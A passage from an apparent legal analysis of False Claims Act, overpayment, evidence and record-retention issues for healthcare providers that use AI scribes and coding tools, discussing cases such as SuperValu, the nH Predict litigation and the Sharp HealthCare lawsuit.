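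### When a provider knows that its reviewers miss errors

A provider that tests its reviewers will learn that they miss errors. The government could then argue, with the test results as its main evidence, that the provider knew its review was unreliable and relied on it anyway, which closely resembles reckless disregard.

*SuperValu* doesn't set a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. The clinic in the earlier example, whose reviewers caught a third of the errors, still had 6.7% of its claims wrong after review. It could reasonably say that it believed any particular claim was true. That would be harder to say if the errors were concentrated in one type of diagnosis. Suppose an audit of 90 new heart failure diagnoses finds that 36 were wrong and that reviewers removed 12 of those. The clinic billed the other 78, of which 24 (about three in ten) were false. If it kept billing new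 heart failure diagnoses the same way after the audit, it could no longer convincingly call the errors honest mistakes.

The risk must also be unjustifiable, so it matters what the provider did with the result. A clinic might argue that its error rate was no worse than before it used AI, that perfect review would be prohibitively expensive, and that it had moved its reviewers to the types of claims most often wrong. The third argument is the strongest. The first resembles the one the court rejected in the Sutter case, and the second doesn't justify ignoring a cheap fix.

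A provider that never tests its reviewers may still be liable, because deliberate ignorance covers a provider that is aware of a substantial risk and avoids checking. A vendor's written warning about errors may be enough to make the provider aware. A provider that has had no warning of any kind may well escape liability.

A good test result also goes out of date. Graves argues that staff who rely on AI for billing may lose the skills they need to check it, which makes effective oversight less likely. If a clinic last tested its coders before it bought the software, the result is weak evidence of what managers could honestly believe three years later.

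### Court rulings since 2023

No court seems to have decided whether a provider is reckless to rely on reviewers known to catch only a small share of errors. The closest rulings since *SuperValu* concern warnings and audits in other parts of healthcare.

*Sheldon*, the case in which Berner listed the four elements, is about a drug manufacturer's audit. Forest Laboratories had to report its "best price" for each drug so that Medicaid would get a comparable rebate. The relator alleged that Forest sometimes gave two discounts on the same drug, such as 15% to a care facility and 18% to the patient's insurer, and reported only the larger one. In 2007 Forest asked CMS to change wording that Forest had understood to require adding the discounts together, and CMS refused. Forest then allegedly audited its rebates and ended the double discounts for most customers, but left some of its most valuable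 customers out of the audit, kept giving them double discounts, and reported its prices as before.

In March 2026 the appeals court ruled 2–1 that these allegations could support a finding of reckless disregard. Berner treated the audit as a sign that Forest knew what CMS expected, but found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Forest had been reckless before CMS proposed the rule. A clinic could face the same inference if it audited office visits and fixed the errors but exempted the hospital diagnoses that brought in the most money.

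The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so it doesn't establish what Forest did or knew. According to Berner, courts since *SuperValu* have overwhelmingly refused to dismiss cases for failure to allege knowledge. A provider usually can't use its own review records to contradict the complaint on a motion to dismiss, so even excellent records may not spare it years of litigation like *Sheldon*, which the relator filed in 2014.

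One decision Berner cites, from a federal court in California in 2024, accepts knowledge where certain facts "should have tipped off the defendants". This wording is less favourable to providers than WilmerHale's reading, because it could cover a clinic that missed those facts through carelessness.

*SuperValu* went to trial in February 2025. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *SuperValu* (2025), the jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims but that the relators hadn't proved any loss to the government. The judge entered judgment for SuperValu and refused a new trial. The relators argued that the company should still pay a penalty for each false claim, a question that the appeals court for that region had left open. An appeal was pending in March 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2026).

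The Chamber, a business group, wants the appeals court to rule out extraordinary penalties where the government has lost nothing. It also argues that a falsehood isn't material just because money is involved. Both points could matter to a clinic whose AI errors cost Medicare a few dollars each.

Defendants can't count on winning such appeals. In September 2025 the same court upheld a jury verdict against the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which had challenged the findings on both knowledge and materiality, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Streck v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2025).

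### Three clinics with the same errors

Suppose three clinics use the same AI scribe, which turns possible diagnoses into definite ones. Each clinic bills Medicare at level 4 for 1,000 visits that should have been level 3, and receives $40,000 too much. The claims are equally false at all three, so liability depends on what each clinic knew.

Northside has no review. Its doctors sign within seconds, its software sends the claims, and nobody audits them. The government would look for evidence that someone at Northside was aware of the risk, starting with the vendor's contract and any complaints from staff. If a doctor had told the manager that the scribe kept adding made-up diagnoses, and the manager did nothing, the case for recklessness would be strong. Without such a warning, Northside could say it trusted the product, but it would have no records to support that, only testimony from managers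 with an obvious reason to deny knowing about the risk.

Every note at Lakeview has a signature and the words "reviewed and verified". Its coding tool raised 400 alerts about chronic diagnoses with no associated drug, test or referral. The billing manager opened a few, saw that some were correct, and switched the alerts off because they were delaying claims. Lakeview has far more paperwork than Northside but is probably in a worse position, because its log shows that a manager learned of the problem and chose not to look further. McGuireWoods expects relators, who are often insiders with access to such logs, to use ignored alerts as evidence of reckless disregard.

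Hill Street tests its reviewers every quarter and audits a random sample of claims against the transcripts. In the latest test, its doctors caught 70% of the seeded errors. When an audit uncovers the fault in the scribe, Hill Street stops releasing claims with new chronic diagnoses until a second person has checked them. It then searches its past claims and refunds the $40,000. The government could point out that Hill Street knew its doctors missed 30% of errors. But Hill Street looked for the errors, acted on what it found and kept none of the money, so the government would struggle to show that Hill Street consciously took an unjustifiable risk.

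If Hill Street had found the fault in March but kept sending affected claims until June, its defence would cover only the claims sent before March. For the later claims, the audit report would be evidence of knowledge.

### The duty to return overpayments within 60 days

Medicare money that a provider wasn't entitled to is an overpayment even if nobody was at fault. The provider must report and return it within 60 days of "identifying" it or by the due date of any corresponding cost report, whichever is later. HFMA (2025) notes that the statute doesn't define "identified" and that CMS didn't issue final rules for traditional Medicare until 2016.

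Those rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023), covered overpayments that a provider should have found through "reasonable diligence". CMS dropped that test effective January 2025. Under the current version, in eCFR's *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments*, a provider has identified an overpayment when it knowingly receives or keeps one. "Knowingly" has the same meaning as in the False Claims Act. Holtzman Vogel's *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule* says the change removes the concern that ordinary negligence could trigger the duty to repay.

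An overpayment that a provider keeps after the deadline becomes an "obligation" under the Act, and knowingly avoiding an obligation to the government is itself a violation, called a reverse false claim. Hale's clinic could therefore have believed the claim was correct in October 2026 and still break the law in 2027 by keeping the $40 after learning that the claim was wrong. An honest review record from October would not be a defence to the 2027 violation.

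Other reverse claims fail because the defendant's duty to pay is uncertain. Gibson Dunn reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a case against an IT company because the company's alleged duty to pay higher visa fees was only "potential or contingent". That argument would do little to help a clinic with an overdue refund, because the overpayment rule expressly creates the obligation to pay.

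### When an AI flag or an audit starts the clock

An AI flag is usually a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim is wrong. In the tests of AI checkers described earlier, nearly half the flags on real radiology reports were false alarms. If someone investigates a flag and confirms the error, the clinic has actual knowledge of an overpayment and the 60-day period begins.

McDermott Will & Emery's *New Year Brings Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule* quotes CMS as saying that the period for reporting and returning an overpayment begins, for a provider actively investigating a potential one, when the provider has actual knowledge of it. CMS set no time limit for this initial investigation. The firm infers that a provider conducting one is by definition neither reckless nor deliberately ignorant, but expects regulators and whistleblowers to dispute what counts as "active".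 Opening a ticket and leaving it for a year probably doesn't count as active investigation.

If nobody looks at the flag, it is harder to say when the clock starts. A single unread alert might show only negligence. But suppose a clinic checks 100 flagged claims, finds that half are wrong, and then ignores the next 500 flags. It has good reason to think about 250 of those claims are wrong too. The government could argue that the clinic was recklessly keeping the money from those wrong claims from the day it decided not to look.

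One confirmed error often suggests that there are others. The rule therefore pauses the deadline while the provider conducts a timely, good-faith investigation into overpayments with the same or a similar cause. According to Holland & Knight's *Final Medicare Overpayment Rules a Mixed Bag for Providers* (2024), the pause applies to the original overpayment and the related ones. It ends when the provider has finished investigating and calculated the total, or 180 days after the provider identified the original overpayment, whichever comes first.

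Suppose an audit tool flags Hale's claim on 1 March 2027:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The tool flags heart failure with no drug, test or referral |
| 10 March | Osei confirms the error; the 60 days begin, and the clinic starts looking for similar claims the same day |
| 9 May | Deadline if the clinic had not looked for similar claims |
| 6 September | Last day of the pause, if the search is still unfinished |
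| 5 November | Deadline after the longest possible pause |

The last date is right only if the clock resumes where it stopped, as the word "suspended" suggests. If the clinic finished its search and calculated the total on 30 June, the deadline would be 29 August. A clinic that estimates the total from a sample must describe its sampling method when it reports the overpayment.

A review record can establish these dates. The clinic needs to show when the flag appeared, who looked at it, when that person confirmed the error and when the wider search began. Without those entries, the government could argue that the clinic knew on 1 March.

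Audit reports create the same duty, whether the auditor is an employee or a consultant. Gibson Dunn describes an operator of psychiatric hospitals that allegedly kept payments its own consultants had identified as overpayments. In May 2026 the company, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million, and the company and executives accepted exclusion from all federal health programmes for ten years.

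### Credit for disclosure and compliance

A provider without a full defence can still reduce what it pays. If its errors were honest, Hill Street would repay $40,000 through an ordinary refund. A provider that suspects it broke the law can instead use OIG's Self-Disclosure Protocol, under which OIG normally settles for at least one and a half times the loss, or $60,000 here. Once OIG acknowledges the disclosure, the 60-day deadline is suspended until the parties settle or the provider leaves the process.

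In court, the damages would normally be $120,000, plus at least $14.3 million in penalties. Under the Act, a judge can reduce the damages to $80,000 if the provider told the government everything it knew within 30 days of learning it and cooperated fully. The provider must also have come forward before any legal action over the violation began, and without knowing of an investigation.

The Justice Department has more discretion in settlements. Under its 2019 guidelines for False Claims Act cases, it gives credit for voluntary disclosure, cooperation and corrective measures, as long as the government recovers its full loss. The department's lawyers may also consider how effective a compliance programme was when they decide whether a violation was knowing. A provider can therefore use its review records long before a trial.

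Companies that receive this credit can still pay millions of dollars to settle. According to Gibson Dunn, a home-health company paid $34 million in January 2026 even after receiving credit for reporting itself, cooperating and dismissing the people responsible. A physical-therapy company that identified its own improper claims and introduced new controls paid nearly $5 million. Gibson Dunn doesn't report how much either company saved by cooperating.

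In criminal cases, prosecutors use a separate Justice Department document, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, to judge whether a company's controls work in practice. Its September 2024 revision added questions about whether the company has controls to monitor its AI's reliability, what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess the AI, and how it enforces accountability for the AI's use. A clinic that had audited its coding before launch could answer the baseline question with figures, which a policy merely requiring "human oversight" would not provide. The document guides prosecutors' decisions but gives companies no right to leniency.

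In its February 2026 guidance for Medicare Advantage, OIG doesn't promise credit for human review either. Snell & Wilmer reads the guidance as a signal that perfunctory sign-off on AI prompts won't satisfy regulators. OIG uses criteria it published in 2016 to decide whether to exclude a provider or require an integrity agreement. Under those criteria, lacking a standard compliance programme raises a provider's risk rating, but having one doesn't lower it. A history of significant, good-faith self-disclosures does lower the rating.

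## How are review records obtained and used in audits and lawsuits?

A payment auditor checks whether the medical record supports the code, so a review record can be almost irrelevant to the audit. The same review record can be decisive for a federal investigator who wants to know what the clinic's managers knew, or for an injured patient's lawyer who wants to know whether the doctor read the note.

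### In a payment audit

When Medicare or another payer audits a claim, it asks for the medical record and compares the record with the code. It doesn't normally ask who checked the note. Suppose a payer audits the hospital stay of Ms Byrne, whose doctor accepted a prompt for anaemia that nobody followed up. The hospital could produce a log showing that a certified coder spent six minutes on her chart before accepting the code. The payer would still reject the code because the chart contains no evaluation or treatment of anaemia.

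Courts have taken a similar view of doctors' signatures. In *Maximum Comfort v. Leavitt* (2007), a wheelchair supplier argued that Medicare could not demand more than certificates of medical necessity signed by doctors. A federal appeals court ruled that Medicare could also require the medical records behind the certificates. A review log is even weaker support for a code, since it shows only that someone looked at the evidence.

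The log is more useful when the dispute is about dates. If Dr Osei had corrected Mr Hale's note the next morning, the saved versions would prove that the correction came before the auditor's request. A provider can also ask Medicare not to recover an overpayment if the provider was "without fault", which depends partly on whether it had a reasonable basis for thinking the payment was correct. A log could help show that basis, although Mr Hale's clinic would struggle because its own doctor knew that Mr Hale had no such diagnosis. Medicare appeals have five levels, and providers generally have to submit all their evidence by the second.

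### In a government investigation

The Justice Department can demand a clinic's records before anyone has sued. Under the False Claims Act, it can send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant documents or information. The demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The recipient has at most 20 days to ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. In *United States v. Markwood* (1995), a federal appeals court treated these demands like other administrative subpoenas, which judges generally enforce if the material is relevant and the burden reasonable. Once the department sues or decides whether to join a relator's case, it must use discovery, the ordinary exchange of evidence between the parties.

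A demand for records about AI-written notes could cover two years of drafts and signed versions, the coding tool's log of accepted suggestions, changes to its settings, and managers' emails about speed. Investigators can look for patterns in these records. A single note signed after 12 seconds has several innocent explanations, but if doctors signed 18,000 of 20,000 notes that quickly, the clinic would need an explanation that applied to 90% of them.

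A relator may already have those logs. Relators give the government substantially all the material evidence they hold and file their complaints under seal, so the clinic may not learn of the suit for years. HIPAA lets employees who believe in good faith that their employer broke the law show patient records to their own lawyer or to a health oversight agency. But employees can't safely take everything. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee copied nearly eleven gigabytes of company files before bringing a False Claims Act suit. The appeals court upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. A coder who exports the alerts that a manager ignored would have a better defense against such a claim than one who copies the whole billing system.

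Many relators now have no inside access. According to Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026), data-mining companies have filed more than 45% of whistleblower suits under the Act since fiscal year 2024. These companies search public data for statistical anomalies, and in April 2026 the Justice Department began a programme to assess how reliable their methods are. A data miner could notice that a doctor's level 4 visits had risen sharply, but the government would need the clinic's logs to tell whether the doctor read the drafts. The government might drop the matter early if those logs showed real corrections, both upward and downward.

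### In a malpractice suit

*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported in September that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted there, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Many malpractice claims settle confidentially.

Lawyers have used audit logs in older malpractice cases. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial judge ordered a hospital to produce an audit log that could show how involved the attending doctor had been. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered another hospital to produce the log for a period after a patient's operation because the log was likely to lead to information about the patient's care.

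Suppose a scribe invents an aspirin allergy, as one did in the audit by Fox and colleagues, and Dr Lind signs the note. A month later, the patient has a fatal heart attack, and an emergency doctor withholds aspirin because of the note. In a deposition, Lind testifies to reading every note before signing it, and the family's lawyer then presents the log.

| Log entry | The family's argument | Lind's possible answer |
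|---|---|---|
| Draft opened 16:40:02, signed 16:40:14 | Nobody can read 500 words in 12 seconds | Lind had already read it in the scribe's phone app |
| No edits | Lind never noticed the allergy | The rest of the draft was right |
| 24 notes signed in 12 minutes | Lind was clearing a backlog | Lind had read them during the day and signed them together |
| Allergy deleted the day after the death | Lind was covering up the mistake | Lind wanted to stop other doctors from relying on it |

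The lawyers would also want the vendor's records, because the app's log would confirm or contradict Lind's first answer. Even if Lind never read the note, the family would have to prove that a competent doctor would have caught the error and that it contributed to the death. But the log may have damaged Lind's credibility on everything else, including what was said at the visit. Lind would have done better to admit under oath to signing some notes without rereading them.

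### Routine checks, lawyers' audits and privilege

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A review record made for each visit doesn't qualify, because the clinic makes it to get its notes and bills right. Copying a lawyer on the record doesn't make it privileged. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that facts don't become privileged by being told to a lawyer. Osei could refuse to reveal what the clinic's lawyer advised, but not whether Osei had read Hale's note.

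Routine compliance work is usually not privileged. In a False Claims Act case against Halifax Hospital in Florida, a federal magistrate judge ruled in 2012 that the compliance department's referral logs were not privileged, although the hospital argued that its legal department oversaw compliance.

An audit is more likely to be privileged if a lawyer directs it in order to advise on a possible violation. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a trial judge ordered a military contractor to give a whistleblower its internal investigation because regulations required such investigations anyway. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the order, holding that it was enough for legal advice to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The appeals court for California and other western states looks instead for the primary purpose, under *In re Grand Jury* (2021).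 The Supreme Court agreed to hear that case but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding which test applies. An audit that a clinic commissioned both to improve its coding and to get legal advice might therefore be privileged in one court but not the other.

Many state laws separately protect peer review, in which clinicians judge their colleagues' work. This may keep some quality checks out of a state malpractice suit, but federal courts often don't recognise the privilege in cases under federal law. In *Adkins v. Christie* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to apply it when a doctor sued a hospital for discrimination. A federal patient-safety law also protects some material that providers assemble for a patient safety organisation, but not original medical or billing records.

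A provider can lose privilege by relying on the protected material. In the classic case, *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a securities fraud prosecution, the appeals court wrote that privilege "cannot at once be used as a shield and a sword". A federal judge in Georgia applied the principle to a False Claims Act lawsuit in *Barker v. Columbus Regional Healthcare System* (2014). The hospital system wanted to argue that it had believed its conduct was lawful, so it had to disclose its lawyers' advice on that question.

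*SuperValu* made the provider's own belief the test of knowledge, so providers now have more reason to argue that they believed their claims were correct. Suppose Hill Street, the clinic that tests its reviewers every quarter, also has a lawyer-directed audit. If the clinic tells a jury that the audit convinced it that its claims were correct, the relator can demand the rest of the audit, including any doubts the lawyer expressed. Relying only on the quarterly tests would waive no privilege, because those tests were never privileged.

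Merely mentioning an investigation doesn't always waive the privilege. Kellogg Brown & Root referred to its investigation in a court filing without expressly relying on the conclusions. The trial judge found that this waived the privilege, but in 2015 an appeals court again ruled for the company.

### Getting a log into evidence

A party offering a log at a federal trial must show that the log is what they claim it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing. The vendor's engineer therefore usually doesn't have to testify, provided the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

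The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. It covers statements by people, not output that a machine generates by itself. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay. By the same reasoning, a log's automatic record that Osei signed at 12:15 isn't hearsay.

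Osei's written reason for deleting heart failure is a person's statement, so the clinic would need an exception to the hearsay rule. Business records qualify under Rule 803(6) if a person with knowledge made them at about the time of the event, the organisation regularly makes and keeps such records, and the other side doesn't show that they are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a railway's accident report because it was mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. If Osei wrote the reason only after a subpoena arrived, it would face the same objection.

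The clinic's opponents can get its employees' statements admitted more easily, because an employee's statement about their own work isn't hearsay when the other side offers it against the employer. The government could therefore use a billing manager's email telling doctors to "just click through", while the clinic might not get the manager's praise for the doctors' thoroughness admitted.

### Proposed Rule 707

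Those rules deal with logs that record simple events. They fit less well when software produces something like an expert opinion, such as a finding that 12% of a clinic's notes contain unsupported diagnoses. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might try to avoid these requirements by offering the software's output without an expert.

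Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. As reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, it would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments." An audit log's time stamp shouldn't have to meet Rule 702's requirements because it isn't an opinion, but an AI audit tool's conclusions about a batch of claims probably would.

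Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. Public comment closed on 16 February 2026, and in early June the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The evidence committee had reviewed it on 7 May (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover computer analysis. A trial lawyers' group objected that the rule was too broad. As of May, it was more than three years from taking effect in any form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707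 Stalls* (2026). Until then, a party that wants to use an AI audit would be wise to bring an expert who can explain and defend it.

### The nH Predict case

Patients are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a program that they say the companies used to deny care after hospital stays. Under the patients' insurance documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" were supposed to make those decisions. The judge let the patients' contract claims proceed, so the case depends on whether the staff and physicians or the program actually made the decisions.

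The companies objected to many of the patients' requests for documents. UnitedHealth argued that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions, and that records of its AI Review Board were irrelevant to a contract dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and rejected the argument that the board's records were irrelevant.

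| What the patients wanted | What Elkins ordered |
|---|---|
| The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Produce them |
| Documents on the tool's design, goals and use | Produce them, including any on whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions |
| The tool's data, rules and source code | Refused as irrelevant to the contract claims |
| Staff evaluations, pay and discipline | Produce them for those who recommend care after hospital stays, not for every naviHealth employee |
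| Names of everyone involved in decisions to end coverage | Produce them for 300 patients' cases, because the full list would run to thousands of employees |
| Investigations into the company's use of AI | Produce the relevant government investigations; internal ones refused |

Elkins refused to order production of the internal investigations because the request was too broad, not because they were privileged, so a narrower request might succeed. She also made UnitedHealth search back to 2017, two years before it says it started using the tool, because changes in training or incentives could show what the tool replaced. A provider in a similar dispute might have to produce records of its coders' targets and bonuses from before it bought its software.

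Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth, citing the volume of records, had its deadline to comply extended from 30 March to 29 April. It produced tens of thousands of documents. In the latest ruling, on 1 September, Elkins let the companies make an amendment to their answer concerning the filed-rate defence, a doctrine that limits courts' power to second-guess prices filed with a regulator. She also gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The patients had objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request to amend came more than a year late. None of these rulings decided whether doctors or the software made the decisions. A similar case against Humana is also at an early stage,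 and written arguments on whether it can be a class action may continue until April 2027 (U.S. District Court, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### The Sharp HealthCare case

Jose Saucedo read the notes from his July 2025 appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego and learned that an AI scribe had recorded it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. His lawsuit, filed that November, alleges that the scribe, made by Abridge, automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo says neither happened, KPBS (2025) reports. He is seeking damages, a correction to his medical record and class-action certification. The complaint cites a California law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation.

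The case was still open in spring 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a later suit against two other Californian health systems. There seems to be no published ruling on whether Sharp's notes were false. The lawsuits have since spread beyond California, and in November *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

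If the recording of Saucedo's visit still exists and covers the start of the appointment, it could show whether anyone asked for his consent. The note can't settle that, because the parties dispute its accuracy. Automatic wording also makes a class action easier to argue, since the same sentence may appear in thousands of charts. If a court found it false in 1,000 of them and awarded $5,000 for each, Sharp would owe $5 million. The allegation could also matter in billing disputes, because a lawyer who can show that a template recorded consent nobody gave will ask the jury to doubt the words "reviewed and verified" in the same note.

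### Keeping less or keeping more

Lawyers who advise providers to keep fewer records have a reasonable argument. An opponent can't quote a deleted draft, and companies may lawfully delete records under a routine policy. The Supreme Court recognised in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that companies commonly adopt such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government.

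That freedom ends when the clinic reasonably expects a dispute. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an influential federal trial court ruling, requires a company to then suspend routine deletion and preserve what may be relevant. A subpoena triggers the duty, and so can a patient's threat to sue or a coder's written complaint that the clinic is billing for false diagnoses. The clinic may also have to preserve files held by its scribe vendor if it has the right to obtain them. Foley & Lardner recommends that vendor contracts specify who owns and controls the AI's output.

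Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the consequences of losing electronic records depend on why they were lost. Suppose a clinic receives a subpoena but forgets to tell its vendor, and the vendor's system keeps deleting drafts after 14 days. If the drafts can't be replaced and the loss harms the government's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the government present evidence about the deletion. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the drafts were unfavourable to the clinic only if the clinic intended to deprive the government of them. If a manager shortened the deletion period the day after the subpoena arrived, a judge could well infer that intent, and the manager could also face prosecution for obstruction.

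State courts, which hear most malpractice suits, can be stricter. In *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court held that negligent destruction of evidence can justify an inference against the party responsible, although the other side must show that the lost evidence was relevant. In a payment audit, the payer can refuse to pay without any such inference if the provider can't produce the record that supports a code.

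Some lawyers want recordings to be legally protected rather than deleted. Henry reports that in *Raphael v. Mantei*, the Washington case about a patient's request for a recording, the American Medical Association and two state groups argued that scribe recordings should be exempt from litigation discovery, like dictation and handwritten notes. The ruling didn't create that exemption, so clinics should assume that an opponent in a lawsuit can still demand any recording they have.

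The lawyer Alaap Shah recommends storing AI records outside the chart, but an opponent in a lawsuit can still ask for all of them. Shah, quoted by Epstein Becker Green, wants the separate repository to show "that you managed the risk responsibly", which it can do only if someone outside the clinic eventually reads it. Keeping only the favorable records would be worse than keeping none, because the gaps would look deliberate.

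The case for keeping more drafts and review records is stronger than the case for keeping fewer. A clinic that deletes its drafts removes evidence that its doctors missed errors, but it can't delete its paid claims, its vendor's warning or the copies that a relator took home. While a relator's suit is under seal, the clinic may have no reason to suspend deletion and can lawfully delete years of records that would have shown its doctors correcting the scribe.
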